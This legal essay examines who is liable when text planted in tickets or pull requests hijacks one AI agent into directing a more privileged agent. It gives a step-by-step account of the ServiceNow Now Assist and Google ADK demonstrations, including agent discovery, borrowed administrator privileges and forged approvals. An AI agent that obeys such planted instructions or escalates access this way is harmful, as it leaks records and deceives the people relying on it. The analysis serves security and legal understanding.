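# Liability when planted content makes one AI agent direct another

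## How planted text makes one AI agent direct another

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions with tools, such as reading files, sending messages or running code. Businesses use agents to answer customers, sort help-desk tickets and check software, and many now connect several agents so that one can pass work to another. An outsider can exploit these connections by planting text where an agent will read it. The agent treats the text as an instruction and directs a second agent to act, and the second agent, which may have much wider permissions, leaks a record or alters a file.

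Those who might have to pay for the loss include the person who wrote the text, the businesses that deployed the agents, and the companies that supplied the platform, the tools and the model. Judges and legislators made most of the relevant rules long before such software existed, so liability depends a good deal on how the software works.

### What an agent does with text

Google built a fairly typical agent to test security measures. It handles returns for a shop by reading the customer's request, writing a short program to calculate the restocking charge, entering the refund in the company's ledger and sending a receipt. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, the agent can make mistakes in the program or the ledger that cost money.

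A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any material the task calls for into one input, which it passes to the model. If part of the text the model returns has the form of a command to a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Because nobody writes out the steps in advance, agents are useful for jobs that differ every time, but the person who sets one up cannot list everything it will do.

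In its *Now Assist and Agentic AI glossary*, the software company ServiceNow calls its agents "autonomous digital workers" that complete tasks on behalf of users. But under the law, an agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so any liability must fall on a person or company behind it.

### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to a US government request for information, says that desktop operating systems trust installed programs and guard the machine against hostile data, and that web applications base their defences on a strict separation of code from data. An attack called SQL injection exploits sites that fail to keep the two separate. A website asks for a surname, someone types a database command into the box, and a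 badly written site runs the command. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this. The site sends its own command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command.

A language model has no such separation. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that current agents generally merge the developer's trusted instructions and the outside data for a task into a single input. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token, or short piece of text. At that level, "there is only ever 'next token'", as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts it in a quotation in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Training makes models likely to follow instructions, and developers also train them to favour the developer's instructions over any that appear in a document. But a sentence in an email reaches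 the model in the same form as a sentence from the developer. This preference is a tendency, and suitably worded text can sometimes overcome it.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by making the model treat text it was only meant to read as an instruction to follow. When the agent's own user types the hostile text, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls this direct injection. With planted content, the user is innocent, and the agent picks up the text from an email, a file or a web page while doing an ordinary job. NIST calls the result agent hijacking. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that an automated screening system will approve it.

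Developers have tried to filter out suspicious text, to train models to rank instructions above data, and to mark for the model which parts of its input are data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* supports this research but doubts that it will solve the problem, because every such measure tries to separate instructions from data in a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection. This matters for liability mainly because a deployer (the person or business that puts an agent to work and gives it access to data, accounts or tools) cannot assume that the model will refuse. Whether a deployer should have foreseen an attack also depends partly on how often attacks succeed, which has to be measured. Demonstrations are frequent, and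 Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four by different research teams in ten days of July, against targets that ranged from Anthropic's browser agent to the memory that an agent stores.

The NCSC prefers to describe an agent as an "inherently confusable deputy". Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority can induce it to use that authority for them. The description suits the legal problem because it shifts attention from the wording of the trick to the authority that somebody had given the agent.

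### How agents pass work to each other

Some platforms let agents find one another. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025) describes an Orchestrator that coordinates the agents on the company's platform. When an agent runs into difficulty, it turns to the Orchestrator, which brings in another agent that can do the job, even if no human planned the pairing.

Agents on different companies' platforms can also exchange messages. A ServiceNow agent can have a web address, called its Agent Card, that lets agents elsewhere find and call it, and ServiceNow allows the same key to be used to look up the agent and to run it. A third route is an ordinary comment. On GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code, a project can be set up so that a comment beginning with an agent's name starts that agent, which takes the rest of the comment as its instructions.

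All these routes carry text from one agent to another, and the usual safeguard is to check whether the sender belongs to the right team, holds the right key or posts from an approved account. These checks don't establish where the request originally came from, so an agent following a stranger's planted text still passes them.

The first agent reads the planted content and then directs the second agent.

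1. Someone plants text. This person, the content author, needs only the ability to write where an agent reads, and filing a ticket or commenting on a public page will often do.
2. The first agent reads the text during an ordinary task, and its model treats part of the text as an instruction.
3. The first agent sends a request to the second agent, or posts something that starts it. The system accepts the request because the first agent is an approved sender.
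4. The second agent acts. It has greater privilege, meaning that it may read, change or trigger things that the content author could not.
5. Harm follows: a leaked record, a false approval, a stolen credential.

In an attack on a single agent, the agent's own tools limit the damage, and a careful deployer can keep those tools harmless. The third step removes that limit, because the damage then depends on the most powerful agent that the first one can reach. The first agent's deployer may not know that this other agent exists. Two published demonstrations show how this happens.

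### ServiceNow's Now Assist

Now Assist is a set of AI features on ServiceNow's platform, which companies use to handle requests to their IT, personnel and customer-service departments. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni published tests by Aaron Costello, who then led its security research. Costello placed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel open only to an administrator. One read and summarised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records across a group of related tables.

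Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. That user filed a ticket with planted text in the description field. When the administrator set the ticket-reading agent to work on it, the planted text diverted the agent to a different task that it had no tools for. The platform then brought in the record-management agent, which opened a ticket the ordinary user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to assign roles, including administrator, to a malicious user and, on a system set up for email, to send information out of the organisation.

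The agents could do this because Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, unless configured otherwise. ServiceNow presents this as an aid to accountability, and in normal use it is a sensible limit, since an agent working for a junior employee can do no more than that employee could. Here an administrator started the interaction, so the agents used an administrator's privileges to follow instructions written by a non-administrator.

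The two agents were connected because three conditions held by default. The model must support discovery, as both models available at the time did. The agents must belong to the same team, and the platform groups them automatically when a customer deploys them to the same channel. Each agent must also be marked as discoverable, which the platform does on publication. AppOmni reports that customers often do not realise their agents have been grouped. Customers can change these settings. They can also require a person to approve an agent's actions, which would have interrupted the attack.

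The Hacker News reported ServiceNow's position that the system works as intended, and the company revised its documentation to state the risks more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also describes the behaviours as intentional design choices. The flaw in that headline is a separate one, which ServiceNow did patch. Costello drew a darker conclusion but described the mechanism in much the same way, telling The Hacker News that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Since nobody disputes how the system behaves, a claimant would have to show that the defaults were unreasonable, that the warnings were inadequate, or that the customer should have changed the settings.

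AppOmni's account calls for some caution because the company sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour and advertises it in the article. Costello also chose the agents and the channel. Still, the two agents came with the platform, and ServiceNow has confirmed the behaviour that the attack relied on. The AI Agent Index, a survey of commercial agents hosted at MIT, classifies the finding as "risk research, not an incident report", which is fair, since no customer is known to have lost anything.

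### Google's Agent Development Kit

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open toolkit for building agents. *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026), an account in the Russian trade press, reports that downloads of ADK's Python version have passed 90 million. The toolkit's source code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), written for the security firm Pillar, describes two classes of agent in that repository. A triage agent read, labelled and commented on incoming pull requests from the public. Other agents, built on Google's Gemini models, were for the project's maintainers, who started an agent by writing a comment that began with its name. The system checked that the comment came from a member, a collaborator or someone else with standing in the project.

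The triage agent met that test. Google's team had not given it a bot account, so it used a stored credential to post through an ordinary user account with collaborator status. An outsider who got the triage agent to post the right comment could therefore start a maintainer-only agent and give it instructions without having an authorized account. The workflow files were public, as Antipov points out, so an attacker could have studied in advance how the agents were linked.

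Lisichkin tested the link between the agents in a replica of the repository with the same configuration, using his own account in place of Google's. The model ignored his early attempts before one worked. On the live repository, another researcher had already used planted text to make the triage agent post a harmless marker. The evidence for the whole chain is therefore strong, but the first step was shown on Google's own system, while the link between the agents was shown on the replica.

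The second agent's credential allowed it to write to issues and pull requests. Lisichkin found that this permission also covered editing other people's comments, submitting approvals and dismissing requests for review. Nobody had restricted which commands the agent could run, so an attacker could have used planted instructions to obtain the credential. The attacker could then have forged a history in which a maintainer appeared to ask for a review of malicious code and the automated reviewer appeared to approve it. A human maintainer relying on that history might have merged the code into a toolkit that many other programs depend on.

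Google paid no bounty for this report under its reward programme for security flaws, on the ground that the attack needed social engineering (deceiving a person) and that a maintainer still had to merge the code. It did credit Lisichkin and harden the repository. A court might see the maintainer's role differently. If a maintainer had merged the code, the merge would have been an intervening cause, an act that comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm. But the purpose of a forged approval is to get the code merged, and it would be odd if the success of the deception excused whoever had made it possible.

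Lisichkin also made a second report, which accounts of the case tend to confuse with the first. The weekend after Lisichkin's original discovery, the repository gained two new automated workflows with a similar weakness. One analysed issues (the reports and requests that users post) and could post the comment that started the other, which wrote code to fix them. The machine that ran the fixing agent held the triage account's credential and a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin reported this on 5 June 2026, and Google had removed the workflows by 2 July. Google assessed the impact as reduced because code passed through a further internal review before reaching its own codebase. When Lisichkin published on 3 August, Google had not yet decided whether to pay a bounty for the second report.

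Pillar, which found the case, calls it the first real-world example of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The vulnerable arrangement was live, but the attack across it ran in a laboratory, and Costello had published a similar handover on a commercial platform nine months earlier. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, a machine-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the episode as an incident because the harm was "demonstrated". The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, and proof that harm could happen is not the same as harm. Lisichkin credits Google's existing controls, such as required human review, with keeping the repository safe.

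The two cases differ in where the agents' privileges came from. In Now Assist, the agents borrowed the administrator's privileges for the length of a task under a rule the vendor had designed, and the vendor's defaults let them communicate with each other. In the ADK repository, the project's own team had given a lasting credential with collaborator status to an agent that read text from strangers. Lisichkin remarks that each component could be defended on its own, since a project may sensibly let one agent sort public submissions and keep a more powerful one for its maintainers. Defendants will often make this argument, but it is weak where a single organisation set up every component and could have reviewed them together. It is stronger where the components belong to different companies.

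### Who might have to pay

Seven roles recur in these disputes. The table shows which party would fill each role in the two demonstrations if a real attacker had carried them out.

| Role | Now Assist | ADK repository |
|---|---|---|
| Content author: wrote the planted text (the attacker, if the purpose was harm) | The user who filed the ticket | The outsider who opened the pull request |
| Host of the content: runs the place where the text sat | The customer company, on ServiceNow's platform | GitHub |
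| Deployer of the first agent | The customer company | Google's ADK team |
| Deployer of the second agent | The customer company | Google's ADK team |
| Tool vendor: supplies the platform, connector or tool through which agents act or reach each other | ServiceNow | GitHub and Google |
| Model developer: trained the language model | ServiceNow or OpenAI, depending on the model chosen | Google |
| User: the person for whom the agent was working | The administrator | Nobody in particular; the triage agent ran automatically |

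One company can fill several roles. Google was deployer, vendor and model developer at once, so a court hearing its case would have little need to divide a loss among those roles. The dispute would be harder if a retailer's agent, misled by a customer's message, called a supplier's agent that ran on another platform and used a different model. Different companies would then hold the contracts, logs and permissions, and each would have a reason to blame the others.

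The likely claimants also differ. In the Now Assist example, the company that deployed the agents would be a victim, along with anyone whose details were in the leaked ticket. In the ADK example, the losses would have fallen mostly on programmers and businesses that installed the toolkit but did not run the agents. A user such as the administrator who asked for a ticket to be summarised does not seem to have done anything wrong, though one who had ignored a warning would be in a weaker position.

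### What a negligence claim requires

A victim can allege a deliberate wrong against the attacker. The usual claim against anyone else would be negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In US law the claimant must prove, each as more likely than not, that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonable person would have done, that the claimant suffered harm, that the harm would not have happened without the breach (factual cause), and that the breach was also a proximate cause of the harm. Whether there was a breach depends on what safeguards were reasonable. Proximate cause limits the consequences a careless defendant must pay for. Courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. A defendant may argue that the attacker's act was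 a superseding cause, one that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. English courts apply broadly the same tests and call the limit remoteness.

The last element is damage, meaning an actual loss. Neither demonstration caused one, so neither could support a claim. Even a claim over a real attack might fail on this element, because courts in both countries often refuse negligence damages for financial loss that comes without injury to a person or damage to property, and copying a business record may cause only financial loss.

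## The view that the attacker alone should be liable

Only the attacker meant any harm. A deployer who left an agent exposed was careless at worst, and often loses data or money too. On this view, the attacker's deliberate wrong comes between that carelessness and the loss, so the victim should sue only the attacker. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017), a law-review study of whether other people's conduct excuses AI developers, traces one defence of such a rule to the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that it steers claimants toward the most obviously responsible wrongdoer.

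Pennsylvania judges made a fuller case after hackers stole the personal and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used the details to file false tax returns. The employees sued UPMC for negligence and lost in both lower courts, as the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania recounted in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and found no generally accepted standard of care for protecting data. The judge also thought UPMC was itself a victim and a better system would not necessarily have kept the hackers out. Two of the three appeal judges agreed, adding that a third party's crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that it was likely.

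These arguments carry over easily to planted content. Prompt injection may never be fully preventable, there is no settled standard of care for connecting agents, and the company that ran the agents may have lost its own records. Making that company pay for a weakness nobody can cure looks like strict liability, meaning liability without fault. But the impossibility of stopping every attack does not mean that a deployer need take no precautions. Judge Musmanno, dissenting in the Pennsylvania appeal court, pointed out that a duty of care can be worth imposing even if it does not prevent all harm. Even if a deployer cannot make the model immune, it can decide which records the agent may access.

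### When a stranger's crime excuses an earlier wrongdoer

American judges often rely on the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the rules it draws from decided cases. The Restatements are not legislation, and each state decides how far to follow them. Three sections of the Restatement (Second) matter most here.

Under Section 442, a court deciding whether an intervening act supersedes should weigh whether the act brought about a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's carelessness threatened, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, and whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant had created. The other three factors, all of which a deliberate attacker satisfies, are whether a third person did the act, whether that person is liable for it, and how culpable that person was.

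Under section 448, a third person's crime or intentional wrong is a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it. This does not apply if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity was likely to arise and that someone might take it. Section 449 also removes the defence where the likelihood of the third person's act was one of the hazards that made the defendant careless. The general rule therefore supports holding the attacker alone liable, but the exceptions remove much of that support.

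The Restatement (Third) replaces most of this with a single test. Under section 34, when an independent act also causes the harm, the defendant is liable only for "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". A man who hands a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child may shoot someone. If the child instead drops the gun and breaks a friend's toe, the man is not liable, because the injury did not result from that risk. A comment to section 34 calls it "anomalous and inconsistent" to find a defendant careless for ignoring the risk of someone's misconduct and then treat that misconduct as an excuse.

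Kowert concludes that most courts now treat a crime like any other intervening event, asking whether it was foreseeable. Some still give criminal acts extra weight and decide borderline cases for the defendant. Och, in *Negligence & AI*, a commentary for the law firm Hogan Lovells, expects courts to split the same way over AI, with some treating downstream misuse as a break in the causal chain and others treating it as foreseeable, especially where safeguards or warnings were poor.

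Two old railway cases reached different results on whether a careless railway is liable for harm that someone else causes deliberately. In Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge (1910), a derailed tank car spilled gasoline into a street and a man ignited it by striking a match. The Kentucky court held that the railway could be liable if the man was lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to start a fire, even though the spill and the injuries were the same either way. In Brauer v. New York Central (1918), a train hit a wagon at a crossing in New Jersey and stunned the driver, and thieves carried off the cargo. The majority made the railway pay for the stolen goods because its carelessness had disabled the one person guarding them. The majority also reasoned that the railway should have expected thieves, since it kept detectives on the train to protect its own freight.

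The judges in both cases were guessing how likely the crime was, and theft from an unguarded wagon is more likely than arson. Brauer is the better analogy for planted content. A business that screens the messages reaching its own accounts department, but lets an agent with access to customers' records read anything a stranger sends, has shown that it knows about the risk.

### What courts have decided about hackers

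The nearest modern precedents concern stolen data. In Dittman, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania set aside the lower courts' decisions and held that an employer who requires personal details and stores them on an internet-connected system must take reasonable care of them. According to Midpage's *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC*, a case-law database summary, the court applied a 1977 Pennsylvania test very close to section 448. In a passage quoted in the law firm Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court's Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach*, the judges reasoned that a cybercriminal might exploit the weaknesses the employees alleged, so the breach was "within the scope of the risk created by" the employer, UPMC. They also allowed a negligence claim for purely financial loss where the duty exists independently of any contract. At least in Pennsylvania, this removes an obstacle that would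 defeat many claims over copied records. But the court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took the employees' allegations as true and made no finding that UPMC had been careless.

*BancFirst v. Dixie Restaurants Inc* (Western District of Oklahoma, 2012) is the ruling that best represents the other side. A bank that issued debit cards sued a restaurant company over a data breach, and the federal judge dismissed the case for good. The claim failed for lack of a duty, largely because the bank complained only of what the restaurants had failed to do and alleged no affirmative act that put it at risk. The judge did not hold that the hackers' crime was a superseding cause. A defendant who owes no duty to guard against criminals does not need that doctrine, so the absence of a duty may be the more useful argument for a company only loosely connected to the harm.

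Another federal court later considered BancFirst in litigation over a breach at the drive-in chain Sonic. In the first of two rulings published by the law firm Severson, the court let the negligence claim proceed on the basis that a business may have a duty to anticipate crime. Evidence then showed that the hackers had used a remote-access login that did not require a second proof of identity, although Sonic's other remote-access logins did. Once Sonic added the requirement, the hackers lost access to the card data. In the later ruling, the court held that a jury could find that the hack was not an independent cause, because Sonic had created the vulnerable entry point. This closely parallels the case of Google's ADK repository, where one loosely guarded credential also let an outsider through a check that otherwise worked.

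In litigation over its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target argued in the District of Minnesota (2014) that it had no duty to protect the claimants from other people's crimes without a special relationship. The claimants replied that they were suing over Target's own conduct, which included switching off security features, and the judge let their negligence claim go forward. The claimants' argument is easier to make when an AI agent is involved, because someone has to act to connect the agent to a mailbox or give it a credential. A vendor whose customer made the dangerous connection is closer to the position of the Oklahoma restaurants.

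A chain of several crimes does not necessarily help the defendant either. In Fraser v. Mint Mobile, a customer alleged that criminals used data from a breach at the phone company to hijack his number, then stole cryptocurrency worth about $466,000. According to Inside Class Actions' *California District Court Dissects Data Breach Case Allowing Some Claims to Proceed* (2022), the court found that the customer had adequately pleaded proximate cause because the crimes followed a "logical progression" over a few days. Two agents can complete their part of an attack in minutes, and the second usually does what the first asked. Like Dittman, though, the Mint ruling concerned unproven allegations.

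English law is more favourable to the hacked company. In Warren v DSG, a customer sued an electronics retailer after a cyberattack. According to the law firm BCLP's *No liability to data subjects for loss of personal information*, the High Court attributed the damage to the criminal hackers and held that any liability of the retailer could arise only under data protection law. The House of Lords had earlier been cautious about imposing liability for strangers' crimes. In Smith v Littlewoods (1987), a Scottish appeal, it held that the owner of an empty cinema was not liable when vandals started a fire that spread to neighbouring properties. Under the EU's data protection regulation, however, a hack does not by itself excuse the company that held the data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the company must prove it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

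### Applying the doctrine to the two agents

Suppose someone carries out the Now Assist attack for real, and a person whose details were in the leaked ticket sues the company that deployed both agents. The company blames the user who planted the text. Whether that excuse works depends on what the company did wrong. If it carelessly let an agent use an administrator's privileges while reading text from people with none, this was careless because of the risk of planted text, so the excuse fails under sections 449 and 34. The excuse may succeed if the company was careless about something else. For example, suppose the company gave a customer-service agent an outdated table of refund rates, and the agent leaked customers' addresses after reading planted text. The outdated table created a risk of wrong refunds, not of leaks, so the attacker alone is liable.

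The claimant need not show that the deployer could have predicted the attack in detail. Kowert describes Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting (1980), in which a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. New York's highest court left foreseeability to the jury because the contractor did not have to anticipate exactly how the accident would happen. Similarly, a deployer could not defend itself by saying that it had not imagined the text's wording or which second agent would receive the request. It could still argue that attacks of this general kind were unknown when it set up the agents, which is a question of evidence.

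A company that runs only the second agent may say that the first agent's request, and nothing the company did, caused the harm. Much of section 442 concerns a third person's act and that person's culpability, and an agent has no culpability. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a study of crimes in which AI agents hire people, observes that the law currently treats AI as software or property, without legal personhood or a guilty mind. Ninth Circuit judges similarly described an AI shopping agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology, although the defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury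 or that others share responsibility.

However, a superseding cause need not be a person, since a storm can be one. Some writers have suggested that a learning system may behave so unpredictably that its behaviour supersedes the developer's carelessness. Kowert rejects this and quotes Posner's remark that a zoo which lets a tiger escape cannot excuse itself by blaming the tiger. The same reasoning applies to a hijacked agent, because the known danger of such software is that it will obey text it was only meant to read. When it does, this cannot excuse the people who failed to contain it.

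The argument changes if two companies are involved, because the business behind the first agent's request may have been careless. Carelessness is less likely than crime to count as a superseding cause, but it can. In Braun v. New Hope Township (2002), a farmer knocked down a "road closed" sign, and the township put it back badly. An accident happened on the road a month later, and the South Dakota court held that the township's repair relieved the farmer of liability. The first agent's deployer could cite this case to argue that the second company took over responsibility for the danger by accepting the request without proper checks. The analogy is imperfect because the township knew that the sign was down, while the second company may not have known that anything was wrong with the request.

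A person often approves the last step, as a maintainer would have had to in the ADK case, and defendants will blame that person too. Criminal lawyers use the term "innocent agent" for someone an offender tricks into completing a crime, and Krook ties that person's liability to what he or she knew. Google DeepMind's paper on "AI agent traps" covers attacks that use a compromised agent to target its human supervisor. The methods include misleading technical summaries and a stream of output that wears down attention, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. If the attacker planned to obtain approval by deceit, that approval is part of the ordinary course of the harm and should not count as a superseding cause.

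An approver who understood that a stranger's text lay behind the request, and approved it anyway, would be a much better candidate for excusing the earlier wrongdoer. Under section 452 of the Restatement (Second), another person's failure to prevent harm does not normally excuse the earlier wrongdoer, but it can if the whole duty to prevent it has passed to that person. A vendor could argue that its contract gave the customer sole responsibility for reviewing each action. The customer could not make the same argument about its own staff, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness.

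### Claims against the content author

These defences do little to help an attacker who is found. But it is hard for the victim to fit planted text into legal wrongs that courts defined for lies told to people and damage done to objects.

Fraud requires a statement that the defendant knew was false and intended someone to rely on, followed by justified reliance and a loss. Much planted text is an instruction and asserts nothing. The reader is also a program, and American courts have not settled whether a program can rely on a lie. England's Fraud Act 2006 avoids this problem in criminal cases because it covers a false representation submitted to a system designed to respond to communications without human intervention. In American civil law, the claim is strongest when the second agent produces something that a person believes, such as the forged approval in the ADK case.

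Trespass to chattels is intentional interference with someone's movable property, and courts have applied it to computers. The claimant normally has to show that the interference damaged or impaired the machine. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's claim because the messages had not damaged or slowed its computers. An attacker whose text causes an agent to delete files is therefore exposed to this claim, but one who obtains a copy of a record without impairing the system may not be.

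The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is a better fit. It is chiefly a criminal statute, but victims can sue under it. For a claim over stolen information, the claimant must show that the defendant obtained the information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access allowed, and that losses reached at least $5,000 in a year. A separate provision, which does not depend on access, covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so this provision suits an altered ledger or a deleted file, while a leak falls under the first.

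The content author usually had permission to file the ticket or open the pull request, but that permission may not be a defence. The Supreme Court held in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The user in the Now Assist test could file tickets but not read other people's, so copying one of those out would seem to exceed authorized access. Robert Morris had permission to use some of the computers through which he released his 1988 internet worm, but the appeal court upheld his conviction because he had used ordinary programs in ways unrelated to their intended function. Using a ticket field to give orders to an agent is arguably similar.

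Access is a harder question. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents away, and Perplexity chose not to send the identifying signal that would have let Amazon block them. In March 2026 a district judge, who thought the question was close, ordered Perplexity to stop.

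On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The judges reasoned that the Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, meaning a person, and that the Assistant's user was the one entering Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Courts must also read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading might make ordinary shoppers criminals. They limited the ruling to the facts before them and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether a company could on other facts control an agent closely enough to gain entry through it. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon in September, leaving the decision in place.

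In the Now Assist test, an administrator started the ticket-reading agent and was entitled to see every record. An attacker's lawyer could use this reasoning to argue that the administrator did the accessing and the person who planted the text did none. But the Ninth Circuit looked to the user because the Assistant was carrying out the user's task. A hijacked agent is carrying out the attacker's task instead, and the judges left the question of control undecided. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argues that a person does the accessing and that the challenge is to work out which person. A court could reasonably pick the attacker, though the rule about ambiguous statutes makes that less than certain.

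Intent should be easier to prove. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Techdirt described a general view that nobody had violated the Act, partly because no human had decided to break in. With planted content, someone did make that decision, and the text itself is often good evidence of their purpose.

### People who plant text without meaning harm

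Researchers at Google DeepMind want future regulation to distinguish passive adversarial examples from active traps built as deliberate cyberattacks. They compare hijacked agents to self-driving cars that encounter manipulated traffic signs. A car may crash because rain has made a sign unreadable or because someone has repainted it, but only the repainting is an attack. The distinction is useful, but it leaves out people who deliberately write for machines without criminal intent.

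Site owners may be the largest such group. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in concluding from the Ninth Circuit's decision that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. The court was ruling on a temporary order under two statutes, and it noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Still, an owner who cannot get an injunction has a reason to put up text telling visiting agents to leave. Such text is like a fence and should carry no liability. Text that makes an agent hand over its user's passwords is more like the spring-loaded shotgun in Katko v. Briney (1971), which an Iowa couple rigged up in an empty farmhouse. The gun badly wounded a trespasser, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld his award of damages because owners may not protect mere property with a device likely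 to kill or seriously injure. By analogy, an owner may turn an agent away or waste its time but may not harm the person who sent it.

Security researchers intend their planted text to work, so consent is a better test of their liability than intent. The Now Assist tests and the ADK replica involved systems that the testers had set up or were entitled to use. The harmless marker on Google's live repository is harder to judge, although Google invites reports through its reward programme. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A claimant would struggle to show a loss from a marker that did nothing.

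Other people plant instructions to influence a decision, or just to play. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* describes a litigant who hid instructions in two filings in a case against the New York Bariatric Group, using tiny white letters, to make any AI model reviewing the filings favour the litigant. A court worker noticed the odd spacing. This was an attempt to deceive, but the natural remedy is a penalty from the court, because an opponent who has lost nothing by it has no damages to claim. The same outlet has covered a LinkedIn user who hid text in a profile that made automated recruitment messages arrive in mock-antique English. Few people would call that user an attacker, though attackers use the same technique to empty databases.

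### The host of the planted text

Victims who cannot find the author may try to sue the website that hosted the text. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually blocks such claims. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. Since Zeran v. America Online (1997), courts have generally applied this rule even when the host knew about the material and left it up. GitHub would therefore have a strong defence to a claim that it should have removed a hostile pull request.

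The protection covers only what a host does as a publisher. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over the design of an app feature that they alleged encouraged dangerous driving, because their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. A claim that ServiceNow should have shipped its agents with different defaults is likewise about ServiceNow's own product, even though the planted text sat on its platform. The protection also does not cover material the defendant helped create. If an agent reads a stranger's text and writes a new comment that starts another agent, the comment is at least partly the work of the agent's operator. The law has not yet settled when a company is the author of what its model writes.

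European hosts have narrower protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host loses its protection for illegal content if it knows about the content and fails to remove it promptly, and the UK has kept a similar rule. Notice therefore matters much more there, and a host that left hostile text in place for a month after receiving a report would have difficulty denying responsibility.

### When the attacker cannot pay

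The obvious objection to making only the attacker liable is that the victim may recover nothing. The attacker can abandon the account after planting the text, may live in a country that does not enforce American judgments, or may have no money. Such a rule will often leave the loss with whoever had the least chance to prevent it.

Defenders of the view reply that a deployer is not at fault merely because the attacker cannot pay. A bank's customers do not become liable for a robbery because the robber got away, and a deployer that took every reasonable precaution is as innocent as the person whose record leaked. Insurance or a public fund can compensate victims without a court having to find carelessness where there was none. These points are right, and they defeat any argument that a deployer must pay simply because it is solvent.

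This view does not help a deployer that really was careless. The Sonic claimants relied on the unprotected login and did not need to show that the hackers were out of reach. Leaving the login unprotected would have been just as careless if the police had arrested everyone involved the next morning. Equally, a deployer that acted well should be protected even when the attacker has vanished. The attacker's disappearance affects how much the victim collects, and may affect how a jury divides the loss among several wrongdoers, but it cannot prove that anyone else did wrong.

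## The view that whoever deployed the agents should be liable

A deployer that left an agent exposed can be liable for its own carelessness even though a stranger caused the harm on purpose. Some writers would go further and make a business liable for its agents much as it is for its staff. The deployer decides what the agent reads, which accounts it uses and which other agents it can reach, and it keeps the savings when the work goes well.

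In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that AI agents are "agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, and a company whose human agent signed a contract in its name would have to honour it. If using software excused the company from liability, it would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

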